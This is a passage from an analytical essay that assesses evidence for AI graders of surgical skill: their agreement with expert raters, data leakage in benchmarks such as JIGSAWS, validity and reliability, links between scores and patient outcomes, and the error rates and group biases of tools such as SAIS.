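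That is a strong result for real operations, particularly given how noisy the referees' scores are, but a model's scores can correlate well with referees' scores and still lead to different decisions about who should pass. The model was also very good at picking out the videos with extremely low or high scores, which are the easiest cases. A qualification system needs to separate surgeons just below the pass mark from those just above it, and referees often disagree about these surgeons.

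### High agreement in simulation

Some of the highest agreement figures come from simulated surgery. In *AI-Driven Qualitative Skill Assessment in Laparoscopic Training*, 50 first- and second-year residents removed a gallbladder from a pig model at a surgical course in Davos in 2024. Expert surgeons and an AI system separately scored the recordings on the GOALS scale. The ICC between the AI and the experts was 0.92 for the total score, and the AI was not noticeably harsher or more lenient.

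The residents were all at an early stage of training, so this figure does not come from mixing beginners with experts. The five surgeons who rated them also agreed closely with each other. The ICC for the average of their total scores was 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.85 for a single surgeon. Japan's referees agreed much less, although they gave pass-or-fail verdicts, which are cruder than total scores and make small differences look large. The simulation was probably also easier to grade, because every resident did the same operation on similar tissue, whereas real patients differ in anatomy, scarring and bleeding.

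The AI system did not always give the same recording the same score. Its test–retest ICC was 0.91, which is good, but a resident close to the pass mark might still pass on one run and fail on the next. A training course can ignore this or average several runs, but an examining board would have to decide in advance how many runs count. Otherwise, a candidate who failed could reasonably ask for another run.

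### Tests on real operations

DeepSkill, which grades surgeons by tracking their instruments, has had a harder test. According to 朱, its developers used video of real operations and then checked it on HeiChole, the set of gallbladder surgery videos that SurgKnowBench also uses. It agreed well with senior experts and told skill levels apart better than residents and attending surgeons did.

The comparison with less experienced doctors is useful, because hospitals sometimes ask them to do the rating when senior surgeons have no time. Still, the result assumes the senior experts are correct. A resident who disagreed with them for a good reason would count as wrong, while a grader trained to reproduce their judgements would have an advantage. If the developers used HeiChole's original student scores, the outside test shows only that DeepSkill can match students. If senior surgeons rescored the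 videos, the test is better evidence but still covers only 33 operations.

A much larger test, on a narrower question, was a competition held by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) to build systems that recognise the critical view of safety in gallbladder removal. The organisers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*). They cut each video to the 90 seconds before the surgeon clips the cystic duct or artery, the last chance to notice a mistake.

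The critical view requires the surgeon to see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder, to have cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, and to have detached the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver. Three surgeons judged one frame from every five seconds of each clip, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The organisers were in touch with 106 potential raters, but only 20 joined the pool, mostly because others dropped out. To join, a rater had to match expert answers at least 75% of the time on a test. Even so, all three raters agreed about all three parts of the view in only 57% of the frames used for the final test.

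Thirteen teams entered and trained their systems on 700 clips, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 300. The main measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system gives its highest probabilities to the frames that meet a criterion. The winning system, from a Stanford team called Farm, scored 69, compared with 59 for an existing method.

Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best systems are approaching expert-level capability, partly because the leading systems easily beat an "expert lower bound". This is fairly weak evidence, because the bound represents an imaginary rater who was outvoted in every disagreement. The organisers constructed it by taking the losing vote whenever the three raters split two to one.

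The lower bound can also be used to calculate how well the real raters performed. It can match the majority only when all three raters agree, so its accuracy shows how often they did. The table compares the real raters with Farm and with a program that always answers "not achieved". That program's figures are based on the share of achieved frames in the whole dataset, while the others come from the test clips.

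| Part of the view | Always "not achieved" vs majority | Two raters vs each other | Farm vs majority | Average rater vs majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tubes only | 88% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Triangle cleared | 76% | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Lower third detached | 86% | 88% | 92% | 94% |

Farm's agreement with the majority is higher than the agreement between two individual surgeons, but slightly lower than an average surgeon's agreement with the majority. The first comparison favours Farm, because a majority of three is a steadier target than one colleague. The second favours the surgeons, because each surgeon's own vote helps to decide the majority. It would therefore not be quite fair for a developer to use the first comparison to call the system better than human, or for a critic to use the second to call it worse.

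For the first part of the view, the program that always answers "not achieved" scored 88%, about 2 points below Farm. Most frames don't show the view, so most of a system's agreement comes from easy negatives. F1, which combines the share of achieved criteria that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, shows the difficulty better. Farm's F1 was 63 overall and 54 for the first part. The systems tended to miss criteria that the surgeons had met, which is unfair to the surgeons but safer for patients than GPT-4o-mini's mistake of crediting criteria that had not been met.

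The organisers also tested the systems on subsets of the clips, divided by factors such as country, recording equipment and whether the surgeon used a robot. They then compared the systems on their second-worst subset results, and Farm's score fell from 69 to 58. A hospital with unusual equipment could therefore get a noticeably worse grader than the headline score suggests, and it wouldn't know unless it tested the system on its own videos.

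Another part of the competition rewarded systems for being uncertain when the surgeons were uncertain. A hospital could use such a system to settle the clear cases and might send the doubtful ones to a person. Farm ranked only ninth of the 13 teams on this measure. The system from the company theator ranked first, after coming second on the main measure. One system can therefore do reasonably well on both, but an accurate grader won't necessarily be uncertain about the same cases as surgeons.

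The organisers left out every operation in which the surgeon changed plan because continuing looked unsafe, for example by switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder. They did this because the test needed videos that ended with the surgeon clipping the duct or artery. But stopping is often the best decision a surgeon can make, and the results don't show how these systems would grade someone who sensibly stopped after failing to get a safe view.

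### Familiar surgeons in the test set

A test can also overstate a grader's performance if the same surgeons appear in both the training and test sets. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data gives the model help on the test that it wouldn't have in real use.

The JIGSAWS dataset, in which each surgeon repeated practice tasks up to five times, shows how this happens. Rezaei and colleagues describe the two standard ways of dividing it into training and test sets. In the first, researchers hold out one attempt by every surgeon and train on the rest, so every surgeon in the test set is also in the training set. In the second, they hold out all of one surgeon's attempts, so the model is tested on a surgeon who was not in the training set.

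Each surgeon in JIGSAWS has the same experience level for all of their attempts, so a model that recognises the surgeon can do very well on the first kind of test without judging the stitching. The review *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) calls the second kind the gold standard for this reason.

*Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2016) compared both ways of dividing the data. The accuracy of its skill classification fell by 16% when the models were tested on surgeons who weren't in the training data. Those models were simple by current standards. A more powerful model might assess unfamiliar surgeons better, but it might also be better at recognising familiar ones, so there is no reason to expect the gap to close just because models become more powerful.

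Many researchers have used the easier test. *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2021) reviewed 25 papers and found that nine held out one attempt per surgeon. Another seven divided the attempts at random, which usually also puts the same surgeon in both the training and test data. According to the review, JIGSAWS is so small that researchers understandably want to train the model on as much of it as possible.

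Holding out whole surgeons doesn't fully solve the problem either, because JIGSAWS has too few of them. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) points out that the dataset has only two experts and two intermediate surgeons. When researchers hold out one expert, the model has to learn what expertise looks like from the other. The model in that paper mostly recognised novices but struggled with intermediates and experts, and the paper concluded that the dataset was too limited to give meaningful results for graders of this kind. Since the other test on JIGSAWS is too easy, the solution is to record more surgeons.

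Newer datasets don't always avoid the difficulty. *SurgSkill-Bench* divides its 214 clips by video, which keeps frames from one clip on the same side of the split, but clips from one trainee may still be on both sides. The clips couldn't be divided by person because the records of who made them are incomplete. *SurgSkill-Bench* states that its results do not show how the graders would do with new participants.

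Some of the results look excellent. The best grader that used only video reached a kappa of 0.87 when its developers chose 16 frames from the moments where the picture changed most. With 16 frames spaced evenly through the clip, the same model reached only 0.49. Better frames may well help, since a frame of an idle instrument shows little about skill. But the chosen frames could also make it easier to recognise a particular trainee or recording session, so an improvement this large should be tested on people who weren't in the training data.

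In a second experiment with the same clips, the developers also gave the models the raters' written comments, which improved some of the results. The same raters had given the scores, so a comment such as "rough with the tissue" partly reveals the score. The developers keep these results separate and don't present them as automatic grading, but someone who took only the highest number from the paper could easily miss the distinction.

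Rezaei and colleagues had a related problem. They split their cataract surgery videos by case rather than by surgeon, so the grader may have been tested on surgeons it had already seen in training. They don't claim that it works for new surgeons in cataract surgery. Their evidence that it works for new surgeons comes from JIGSAWS, in which eight people did practice tasks rather than real operations.

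### How much of the evidence is from real practice

Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, found 37 studies that used AI to assess skill or train surgeons in general surgery. Only about five used material from real operations. Three reported testing at another institution or at several centres. The systems typically classified skill correctly 75% to 90% of the time, but these figures come mostly from tests on simulators and at the institutions that supplied the training data.

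Mainwaring and colleagues reviewed studies of gallbladder removal, excluding simulation studies unless researchers had applied the tool to real operations. In the 13 AI studies that remained, they found strong results on the developers' own data but a lack of external validation (tests on data from elsewhere). Three of the systems had run live during operations.

Both reviews predate DeepSkill and other recent work. DeepSkill had an outside test, which most earlier studies lacked, but it used only 33 videos. Nobody has yet shown that an AI grader agrees with experts across a large and varied group of surgeons new to the system.

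### Written answers in a licensing examination

The evidence for machine grading is stronger in written examinations, where the task is easier. The Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination has included questions in which candidates read about a patient and write a short answer, such as the diagnosis or the next test to order. Latifi, Gierl and colleagues (2016), in *Using Automated Scoring to Evaluate Written Responses in English and French on a High-Stakes Clinical Competency Examination*, used answers that physicians had already marked to train software to mark six of these questions.

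The software gave the same mark as the human markers for 7,643 of 8,007 answers (about 95%). Human markers agreed with each other about 5 percentage points less often. Some of the software's agreement comes from answers that were plainly right or wrong, so the percentage is more informative when compared with human agreement on the same kind of answer.

A small error rate per answer can still affect many candidates. If mismatches were independent, about 24% of candidates who answered all six questions would get at least one mark that differed from the human one. The figure would be about 47% for two human markers who agreed on 90% of answers. Most of these differences would not change whether someone passed, because the examination has many other questions.

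The software did much better than graders of surgery for several reasons. Every candidate answers the same question, and physicians can write down in advance which answers earn the mark. The text is a complete record of what the candidate submitted, whereas a video shows only part of what a surgeon did. An examination can also supply hundreds or thousands of marked answers to one question, all from different people, so a model gains little from recognising anyone's style.

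The council could also check the software against new human marks whenever it introduced a question. A hospital can't do the same for an operation, because no two patients present quite the same problem, and having two surgeons rescore every video would bring back the cost the machine was meant to remove. The hospital could instead have surgeons rescore a random sample, but if they agreed as often as the Japanese urologists did, the sample would have to be fairly large. If the grader matched a referee on 75% of 100 videos, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points, wide enough to include both the 69% at which the referees matched each other and the 81% expected of a perfect grader.

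## Whether the score measures competence

An AI grader that agrees with expert raters has learned to score recordings as they do. This helps a hospital only if the experts' scores measure what the hospital thinks they measure. If experts gave higher marks to faster surgeons, and speed had nothing to do with safety, a grader could match the experts perfectly and still be useless for identifying safe surgeons. Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning people give to a score and the decision they base on it.

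The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument in which each step needs its own evidence. Suppose an AI grader gives a surgeon 21 out of 25 on the GOALS scale for one gallbladder removal, and the hospital then lets the surgeon operate unsupervised. The hospital has assumed four things:

1. The surgeon's work in that operation deserved a 21 (scoring).
2. The surgeon would average about 21 over many such operations (generalisation).
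3. Surgeons who average 21 on video do well in real practice, including the parts that no camera records (extrapolation).
4. Doing that well is good enough for the surgeon to operate alone (decision).

Agreement with experts mainly supports the first assumption. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another.

### From the operation to the score

A score fails to measure a surgeon's competence if something other than the surgeon's work changes it. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, name equipment, camera angle, body build and preferred operating style as possible causes. They argue that high accuracy in a laboratory does not show that a score is valid for credentialing. If the better surgeons at one hospital happen to use the newer camera, for example, a grader can do well on that hospital's test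 videos by relying on differences between the cameras.

Even a measure that separates good surgeons from weaker ones may be hard to interpret. In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded the hand positions of 16 surgeons during robotic prostate removal at a hospital in Kobe. They compared proctors, who hold a Japanese qualification for expert robotic surgeons, with the rest. The clearest difference was in how often the left hand reached a peak in speed, which was about once every 11.5 seconds for proctors and about once every 12.7 seconds for the others.

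Ueki and colleagues think the peaks may come from recurring actions such as driving the needle, but hand positions alone can't confirm this. They also warn that inefficient movement can produce peaks. A surgeon with a low score would not know what to do differently.

Supporters of AI grading can reply that human raters also react to irrelevant things and often can't explain their marks. An AI grader has the advantage that researchers can test it for such reactions by changing the camera or the frame rate and scoring the same operation again, but this only helps if someone runs the tests.

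Some mistakes would go undetected in those tests because they concern the patient. Velicki and colleagues give the example of a system that flags a surgeon for moving the instruments too much. The cause might be poor technique, awkward anatomy or a sensible change of plan, and they would have an experienced surgeon work out which. This works well in training, but in an examination someone would have to do it for every flagged operation before the score could count.

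### From one operation to many

A surgeon's score on one video depends partly on the patient and the day. For the second step, reliability means the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between surgeons. If one video has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average score over k videos:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.4. With six videos, R = (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. Test designers often treat 0.8 as a minimum for decisions about individuals, and many want 0.9 when the stakes are high.

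| Reliability of one video | Videos needed for 0.8 | Videos needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

The 0.4 is only an illustration. To find the real figure for a particular procedure and scale, researchers have to score several operations by each of many surgeons. They can't use the agreement figures that developers usually report. For example, the ICC of 0.92 for residents operating on pig models in Davos measures agreement between two sets of scores for the same recordings, so it doesn't show whether a resident who did well on one gallbladder would do well on the next.

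A perfectly consistent grader would reduce the number of videos needed, but not to one. Suppose that differences between surgeons contribute 4 units of variance to the scores, differences between one surgeon's own operations contribute 4, and rater error contributes 2. One video then has a reliability of 4/10, or 0.4. Removing all the rater error raises this to 4/8, or 0.5, so the hospital needs four videos instead of six. Having more experts watch the same video can't raise its reliability above 0.5 either.

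AI graders have a strong advantage at this step, because they could score every operation a surgeon does. A hospital that struggles to find two experts to score one video could have 50 AI scores a year for each surgeon, enough for a reliable average even if each score was quite noisy.

Averaging only removes errors that vary from video to video, though. If the grader takes two points off because of the hospital's camera, it will do so on each of the 50 videos, and the average will be very reliable but two points too low.

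The formula also assumes that the videos are a fair sample of the surgeon's work. Japanese applicants choose which operation to submit, and presumably choose one that went well. Their scores are better evidence of what they can do with a suitable patient on a good day than of what they usually do. A hospital could avoid this by recording every operation or a random selection. It would then have to adjust the scores for difficulty, or the surgeons who accept the hardest patients would get the lowest averages.

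### From scores to patients

Researchers usually test the third step by comparing surgeons' scores with what happened to their patients. The best-known study is *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). In it, 20 Michigan surgeons each submitted one representative video of a gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. The researchers compared these ratings with complications among 10,343 patients in an audited registry.

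The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Complication rates were 14.5% for the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated quarter also had higher rates of death (0.26% against 0.05%) and repeat operations (3.4% against 1.6%). These differences are striking because each surgeon was rated on one video, and random error in the ratings would normally make such a link look weaker.

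But each quarter contained only five surgeons, so one or two unusual surgeons could account for much of the gap, however many patients they had. The study also can't show that better technique caused the better results, because surgeons with good technique may also choose patients more carefully or work with better teams.

*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter replying to the study of the same title, objected that surgeons do this operation in a fairly standard way and that the finding might not hold for other operations. Later research gives the objection some support. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) covered 25 surgeons doing a less demanding obesity operation and found no significant correlation between their skill ratings and overall complications (0.21).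 With so few surgeons, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Patients of the highest-rated surgeons in that study did have less bleeding than patients of the lowest-rated (0.85% against 1.27%) and fewer repeat operations (0.24% against 0.92%). However, 83% of the highest-rated surgeons used buttressing, which reinforces the line of staples across the stomach, and none of the lowest-rated did. Some of the difference in bleeding might therefore come from a choice of materials that any surgeon could copy.

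Ratings designed for a specific operation may work better. In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy*, surgeons judged how close each video came to the best technique for that operation. Surgical complication rates were 1.54% in the top quarter by rating and 2.75% in the bottom quarter. Surgical complications are a narrower outcome than the overall complications in the study by Varban and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other.

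How well a score predicts results also depends on the outcome chosen. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) looked at gastric bypass patients in the Michigan programme a year after surgery. Patients of the highest-rated and lowest-rated surgeons had lost about the same share of their excess weight (67.2% and 68.5%). Diabetes had resolved slightly more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%). The ratings were therefore much better at predicting whether patients got through the operation safely than how much weight they lost or whether their diabetes resolved.

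Some evidence also comes from cancer surgery. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of Michigan urologists who removed part of a kidney, linked higher skill ratings to less heavy bleeding, fewer readmissions and less cancer left at the cut edge. Some of these links are odd, as the paper notes. For instance, how well a surgeon frees the kidney from neighbouring organs may not directly affect whether cancer remains at the edge. The paper suggests that ratings of single steps may reflect the surgeon's overall skill. The ratings might also reflect something else that good surgeons have in common, such as a better hospital.

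### Outcomes by qualification in Japan

Akagi and colleagues report that surgeons who passed Japan's video examination had fewer complications than those who failed. The referees disagreed about roughly three videos in ten, which would tend to make any real difference look smaller.

Over the first five years, this difference was statistically significant for stomach and bowel surgeons but not for surgeons in the group that included gallbladder removal. Removing an uninflamed gallbladder may be too easy to reveal much about skill. If so, AI graders trained on videos of routine gallbladder removals will have the same problem.

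Akagi and colleagues then used a national registry to study 50,654 stomach cancer operations and 41,239 rectal cancer operations from 2014 to 2016. They compared certified surgeons with all other surgeons, including those who had never applied for certification. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no clear difference in overall complications. The odds of death after stomach surgery were 23% lower with a certified surgeon, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to 6% higher.

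Certified surgeons' patients had fewer leaks where the stomach had been joined to the bowel (1.7% against 2.0%), about one fewer in every 320 operations. After rectal surgery, the difference in leaks was not statistically significant, and certified surgeons' patients more often had a blocked or paralysed bowel.

Certified surgeons may look worse than they are because they take harder cases. In rectal surgery, 11.1% of their patients had already received chemotherapy, compared with 5.0% of other surgeons' patients. The researchers adjusted for this, but the registry doesn't record some things that make an operation difficult, such as how many lymph nodes the surgeon had to remove.

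The number of operations predicted survival better than the certificate did. For stomach surgery, the odds of death were 59% lower in the group with at least 42 keyhole operations a year than in the group with 17 or fewer. Anyone using a video score for credentialing should therefore check that it adds information beyond a count of operations.

### Outcome evidence for AI graders

An AI grader doesn't inherit the evidence for human ratings just by agreeing with them. Suppose that its scores correlate at 0.8 with expert ratings, and that the ratings correlate at 0.5 with good outcomes. The correlation between its scores and good outcomes could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92:

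(0.8 × 0.5) ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40 ± 0.52

The grader might have learned exactly the part of the ratings that matters to patients, or mostly other parts. To find out, developers have to compare its scores directly with patient outcomes.

Kiyasseh and colleagues did a preliminary test of this kind with SAIS. When it graded a clip of needle driving as high skill, the patient's odds of having regained bladder control three months after surgery were 1.31 times as high as when it graded the clip as low skill. But each patient had several clips and only one outcome, so the clips provide less evidence than the same number of clips from different patients would. When the researchers combined the clips from each operation, the odds ratio rose to 1.89, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 3.76, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

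Mainwaring and colleagues had found no studies linking scores to outcomes in gallbladder surgery, but there is now some evidence. STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026), a newsletter summary of a paper in *Annals of Surgery*, describes an analysis of 234 recorded robotic gallbladder dissections. Motion data scored 0.97 out of 1 for distinguishing attending (fully qualified) surgeons from trainees, but only 0.72 for predicting outcomes.

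Researchers normally score such tests by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.97 means that, given one operation by an attending surgeon and one by a trainee, the model would rank the attending surgeon's higher 97% of the time. Clinical details alone also scored 0.72 for predicting outcomes, and adding the motion data raised this only to 0.75. A hospital that already knew how ill its patients were would therefore have learned little more about their likely outcomes from the surgeon's movements.

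The surgeon's movements may still matter. Many patients do well after clumsy surgery and some do badly after excellent surgery, so one operation's score is unlikely to predict its outcome very accurately. Averages over many operations might better show which surgeons have more complications, but an AUC of 0.97 for predicting experience is no evidence that they do.

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, tried to predict patients' outcomes without grading the surgeon's skill. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes F2O, a system that analyses the part of a robotic prostate removal in which the surgeon separates the prostate from the nearby nerves. It identifies gestures such as peeling, spreading and cutting, of which there are about 270 in ten minutes of surgery. A second model used the pattern of gestures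 to predict which of 138 patients would have recovered erectile function after a year.

The software's predictions were right 79% of the time (confidence interval 67% to 91%), compared with 75% (64% to 86%) when people had labelled the gestures by hand. The intervals overlap heavily, so this is not evidence that the software is better. It may also be only modestly better than guessing. If about a third of the patients recovered, predicting no recovery for everybody would be right about 67% of the time.

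Patients recovered more often when surgeons spent longer peeling and spreading tissue, and less often when they made heavy use of instruments that cut or seal with energy. The link with energy is plausible because heat can damage nerves. But some surgeons may have used more energy because their patients were bleeding more, in which case the gestures partly reflect the patient's condition.

The researchers tested 2,484 features of the gesture sequences, and about 124 would look statistically significant by chance even if none were linked to recovery. They point out that 25 features were among the 50 strongest with both the software's labels and the human ones. But both sets of labels describe the same patients, so the overlap mainly shows that the software labels gestures much as people do. Confirming the link with recovery would require data from new patients.

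The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2026. According to HospiMedica's *AI Analyzes Surgical Movements to Improve Prostatectomy Outcomes*, Andrew Hung, one of the researchers, said the aim was to find the techniques with the best results so that surgeons could learn from them. The evidence supports this use better than it would support credentialing. If gestures counted towards a credential, their link with recovery might also weaken once surgeons had trained to produce the right ones.

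### Skill or seniority

Many developers have tested their scales by checking whether experienced surgeons score higher than beginners. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* counted 26 tools that researchers had validated in this way, while only 12 articles compared scores with patient outcomes. A scale that fails this test is clearly no good, but passing it is weak evidence that the scale measures competence, because experienced surgeons differ from beginners in many ways, some of which have little to do with safety.

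A board needs to know which attending surgeons are competent. A grader could be excellent at separating attendings from trainees, which a board can do without software, and still be no better than chance at separating competent attendings from incompetent ones.

Small samples make the problem worse. In *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass*, Li, AbuHasan and colleagues (2025) compared two experienced surgeons with six trainees across 31 operations. With only two experienced surgeons, a difference between the groups might just reflect those surgeons' individual habits.

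In the Kobe study, a model that used all 25 motion measures had an AUC of 0.888 for identifying proctors when the same surgeons appeared in training and testing. This fell to 0.571, close to chance, when Ueki and colleagues tested it on surgeons who weren't in the training data. Models with only three measures did much better on new surgeons, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.84. This is probably because the larger model had learned to recognise individual surgeons, while the smaller ones relied on motion patterns that proctors share.

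This shared quality may not be competence. To become a proctor, a urologist needs at least 40 robotic operations as the main surgeon, a publication or conference presentation, and a training seminar, but doesn't have to show good results with patients. In this sample, 4 of the proctors' 68 patients had a leak, compared with 1 of the other surgeons' 30. More of the proctors' patients had regained bladder control after three months (46% against 23%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and had mostly disappeared by six months (59% against 53%). These results don't show that proctors are safer, though the sample is too small to rule it out.

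Human skill ratings seem to measure more than seniority. Scally and colleagues found that the highest-rated and lowest-rated surgeons both averaged 11 years in practice. Among the surgeons Varban and colleagues studied, the top-rated did about three times as many sleeve operations a year as the lowest-rated, so the ratings may partly reflect how much a surgeon has recently operated. That isn't a flaw in the ratings if operating more made those surgeons better.

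Experience may also matter in ways a grader doesn't record. *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance*, which looked at the same nerve-sparing step as F2O, found that patients' recovery rates varied with the surgeon's experience even when surgeons chose similar gestures. Perhaps the experienced surgeons peeled more gently or in a better place. A grader that counts gestures would give them the same score as their less experienced colleagues.

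A better test would compare attending surgeons with similar caseloads to see whether those with higher AI scores have fewer complications. It would need many more surgeons than the studies described here, which mostly have about 20.

### From practice to a decision

Even if a score predicts how well surgeons do, someone still has to decide what to do about a low one, and it helps to know the score at which patients start to come to harm. The review *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a rare attempt to find that score, in 61 keyhole stomach operations. When the surgeon's OSATS score was 29 or less, the odds of a major complication or other poor short-term outcome were about 6.5 times as high as with a higher score. The confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 26, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The cutoff of 29 also applies to single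 operations, and a good surgeon may occasionally score below it.

Hospitals can reasonably argue that an AI score doesn't have to be perfect to be worth adding, because they have to make these decisions anyway and currently rely on certificates, counts of operations and colleagues' opinions, which are also imperfect. That is a good reason to test whether hospitals make better decisions with the score than without it, and to start with decisions that are easy to reverse. A low score needs much less evidence behind it if it leads to a colleague watching the surgeon's next three operations than if it leads to the surgeon losing permission to operate.

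Some surgeons would be hard to judge even with an excellent measure of technique. For example, one surgeon might remove gallbladders quickly and fluently but operate on many people who don't need surgery, while another is slow but chooses patients well.

| | Fluent surgeon | Slow surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed the operation | 100 | 100 |
| Complications among them | 5 | 4 |
| Patients who did not need it | 100 | 0 |
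| Complications among them | 1 | 0 |
| Overall complication rate | 3% | 4% |

The fluent surgeon would probably score higher for technique and also has the lower complication rate. That rate is lower only because this surgeon operated on 100 people who didn't need surgery, and such people tend to be healthier and have fewer complications. Among patients who needed surgery, the fluent surgeon did slightly worse. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would correct the comparison, but it wouldn't show that 100 of the operations were unnecessary.

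Graders of surgical video don't see these decisions because surgeons make them before the recording starts, and research on other ways of measuring surgeons hasn't provided a good way to assess them either. *Surgical Sabermetrics*, a review of studies that used technology to assess non-technical skills such as awareness and teamwork in the operating room, found 57 that measured mental workload and none that measured decision-making during surgery. Velicki and colleagues say that trainees learn when not to operate by watching and talking to experienced surgeons, and that this knowledge is hard to encode. An AI system with access to patients' records might assess this knowledge, but its developers would need new evidence for all four steps.

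Slowness is a bad sign on average. In the study by Birkmeyer and colleagues, the lowest-rated surgeons took 137 minutes for an operation that took the highest-rated 98 minutes. But in the Cedars-Sinai study, longer operations were associated with better recovery. A grader that learned from the first kind of operation to penalize slowness could give low scores to careful nerve-sparing work.

A hospital also couldn't trust the slow surgeon's record over the video, because four complications in 100 operations are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%. A sensible hospital would have an experienced colleague watch the slow surgeon operate, and a low score might well lead to that. But the fluent surgeon has a high score and few complications, so the hospital would have no obvious reason to check.

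## Wrong passes, wrong fails and who receives them

An AI grader can wrongly rate good work as poor (underskilling) or poor work as good (overskilling). When a grade decides whether someone may practise, underskilling leads to wrong fails and overskilling to wrong passes.

A wrong fail mostly harms the surgeon, who may lose income, spend months retraining or lose a career. It can also harm patients, who wait longer when a hospital stops a competent surgeon from operating. A wrong pass mostly harms patients, who can't know that the score was wrong. It can harm the surgeon too, because a surgeon with a high score has little reason to ask for help until an operation goes badly.

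### How many flags are right

The grader that Igaki and colleagues trained on Japanese qualification videos gives a rough idea of what to expect if a hospital uses AI to pick out surgeons for review. It flagged 82.2% of the low-scoring videos (its sensitivity) and correctly left 93.3% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

If 100 of 1,000 surgeons are below standard, a grader with these figures catches about 82 of them and misses 18. It also flags 6.7% of the 900 competent surgeons, or about 60 people, so only 58% of its flags are right. If just 20 of the 1,000 are below standard, the same grader catches about 16 and flags about 66 competent surgeons, so only 20% of its flags are right. The percentage drops because there are far fewer poor surgeons to find.

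These numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows what share of surgeons is below standard, and a low-scoring video doesn't prove that a surgeon is incompetent. The grader's figures also come from videos with extreme scores, which are the easiest to grade.

If the hospital moves the cut score to reduce one kind of error, it will get more of the other. The table assumes that the scores of competent and below-standard surgeons follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the reported figures.

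| Cut score | Below standard: caught | Below standard: missed | Competent: flagged | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if only 2% are below standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 54 | 46 | 9 | 86% | 52% |
| As reported | 82 | 18 | 60 | 58% | 20% |
| Higher | 94 | 6 | 180 | 34% | 9% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom row catches 12 more below-standard surgeons but also flags 120 more competent ones, or ten for each additional correct flag. That may be worthwhile if a flag only means that a colleague observes the surgeon, but not if it means suspension.

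Grading a second video from everyone who was flagged would help most if the grader's errors on the two videos were independent. In that case, only about 4 competent surgeons would be flagged twice, and 94% of the double flags would be right, although 32 below-standard surgeons would now get through. But the errors probably aren't independent. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* points out that skill classifiers compare a surgeon with what is typical at each skill level. They may therefore mark down surgeons with an unusual technique even if their patients do no worse. A second video of the same technique would probably get the same wrong grade.

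### Unequal errors in robotic surgery

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested whether SAIS, their grader for stitching in robotic prostate surgery, made more mistakes about some groups of surgeons than others. They trained it at the University of Southern California (USC) and tested it there, at St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and at Houston Methodist Hospital. For needle handling and needle driving, they compared surgeons by caseload and by their patients' prostate size and cancer severity. They counted surgeons with more than 100 robotic operations as experts and the rest as novices.

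Their main measure was the negative predictive value, which here means the share of "low skill" verdicts that are correct. They chose it because a board or hospital would need to know how far to trust a verdict it received. By their definition, SAIS has an underskilling bias if this share differs between groups, and an overskilling bias if the share of "high skill" verdicts that are correct differs.

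| Skill | Hospital | Less reliable "low skill" verdicts | More reliable "low skill" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle handling | USC | Novices: 0.71 | Experts: 0.75 |
| Needle handling | USC | Smaller prostates: 0.71 | Larger prostates: 0.75 |
| Needle handling | St. Antonius | Smaller prostates: 0.80 | Larger prostates: 0.93 |
| Needle handling | Houston | Smaller prostates: 0.73 | Larger prostates: 0.88 |
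| Needle driving | USC | Experts: 0.75 | Novices: 0.85 |
| Needle driving | Houston | Novices: 0.57 | Experts: 0.80 |

The value of 0.57 for novices' needle driving in Houston means 43% of the "low skill" verdicts on their clips were wrong.

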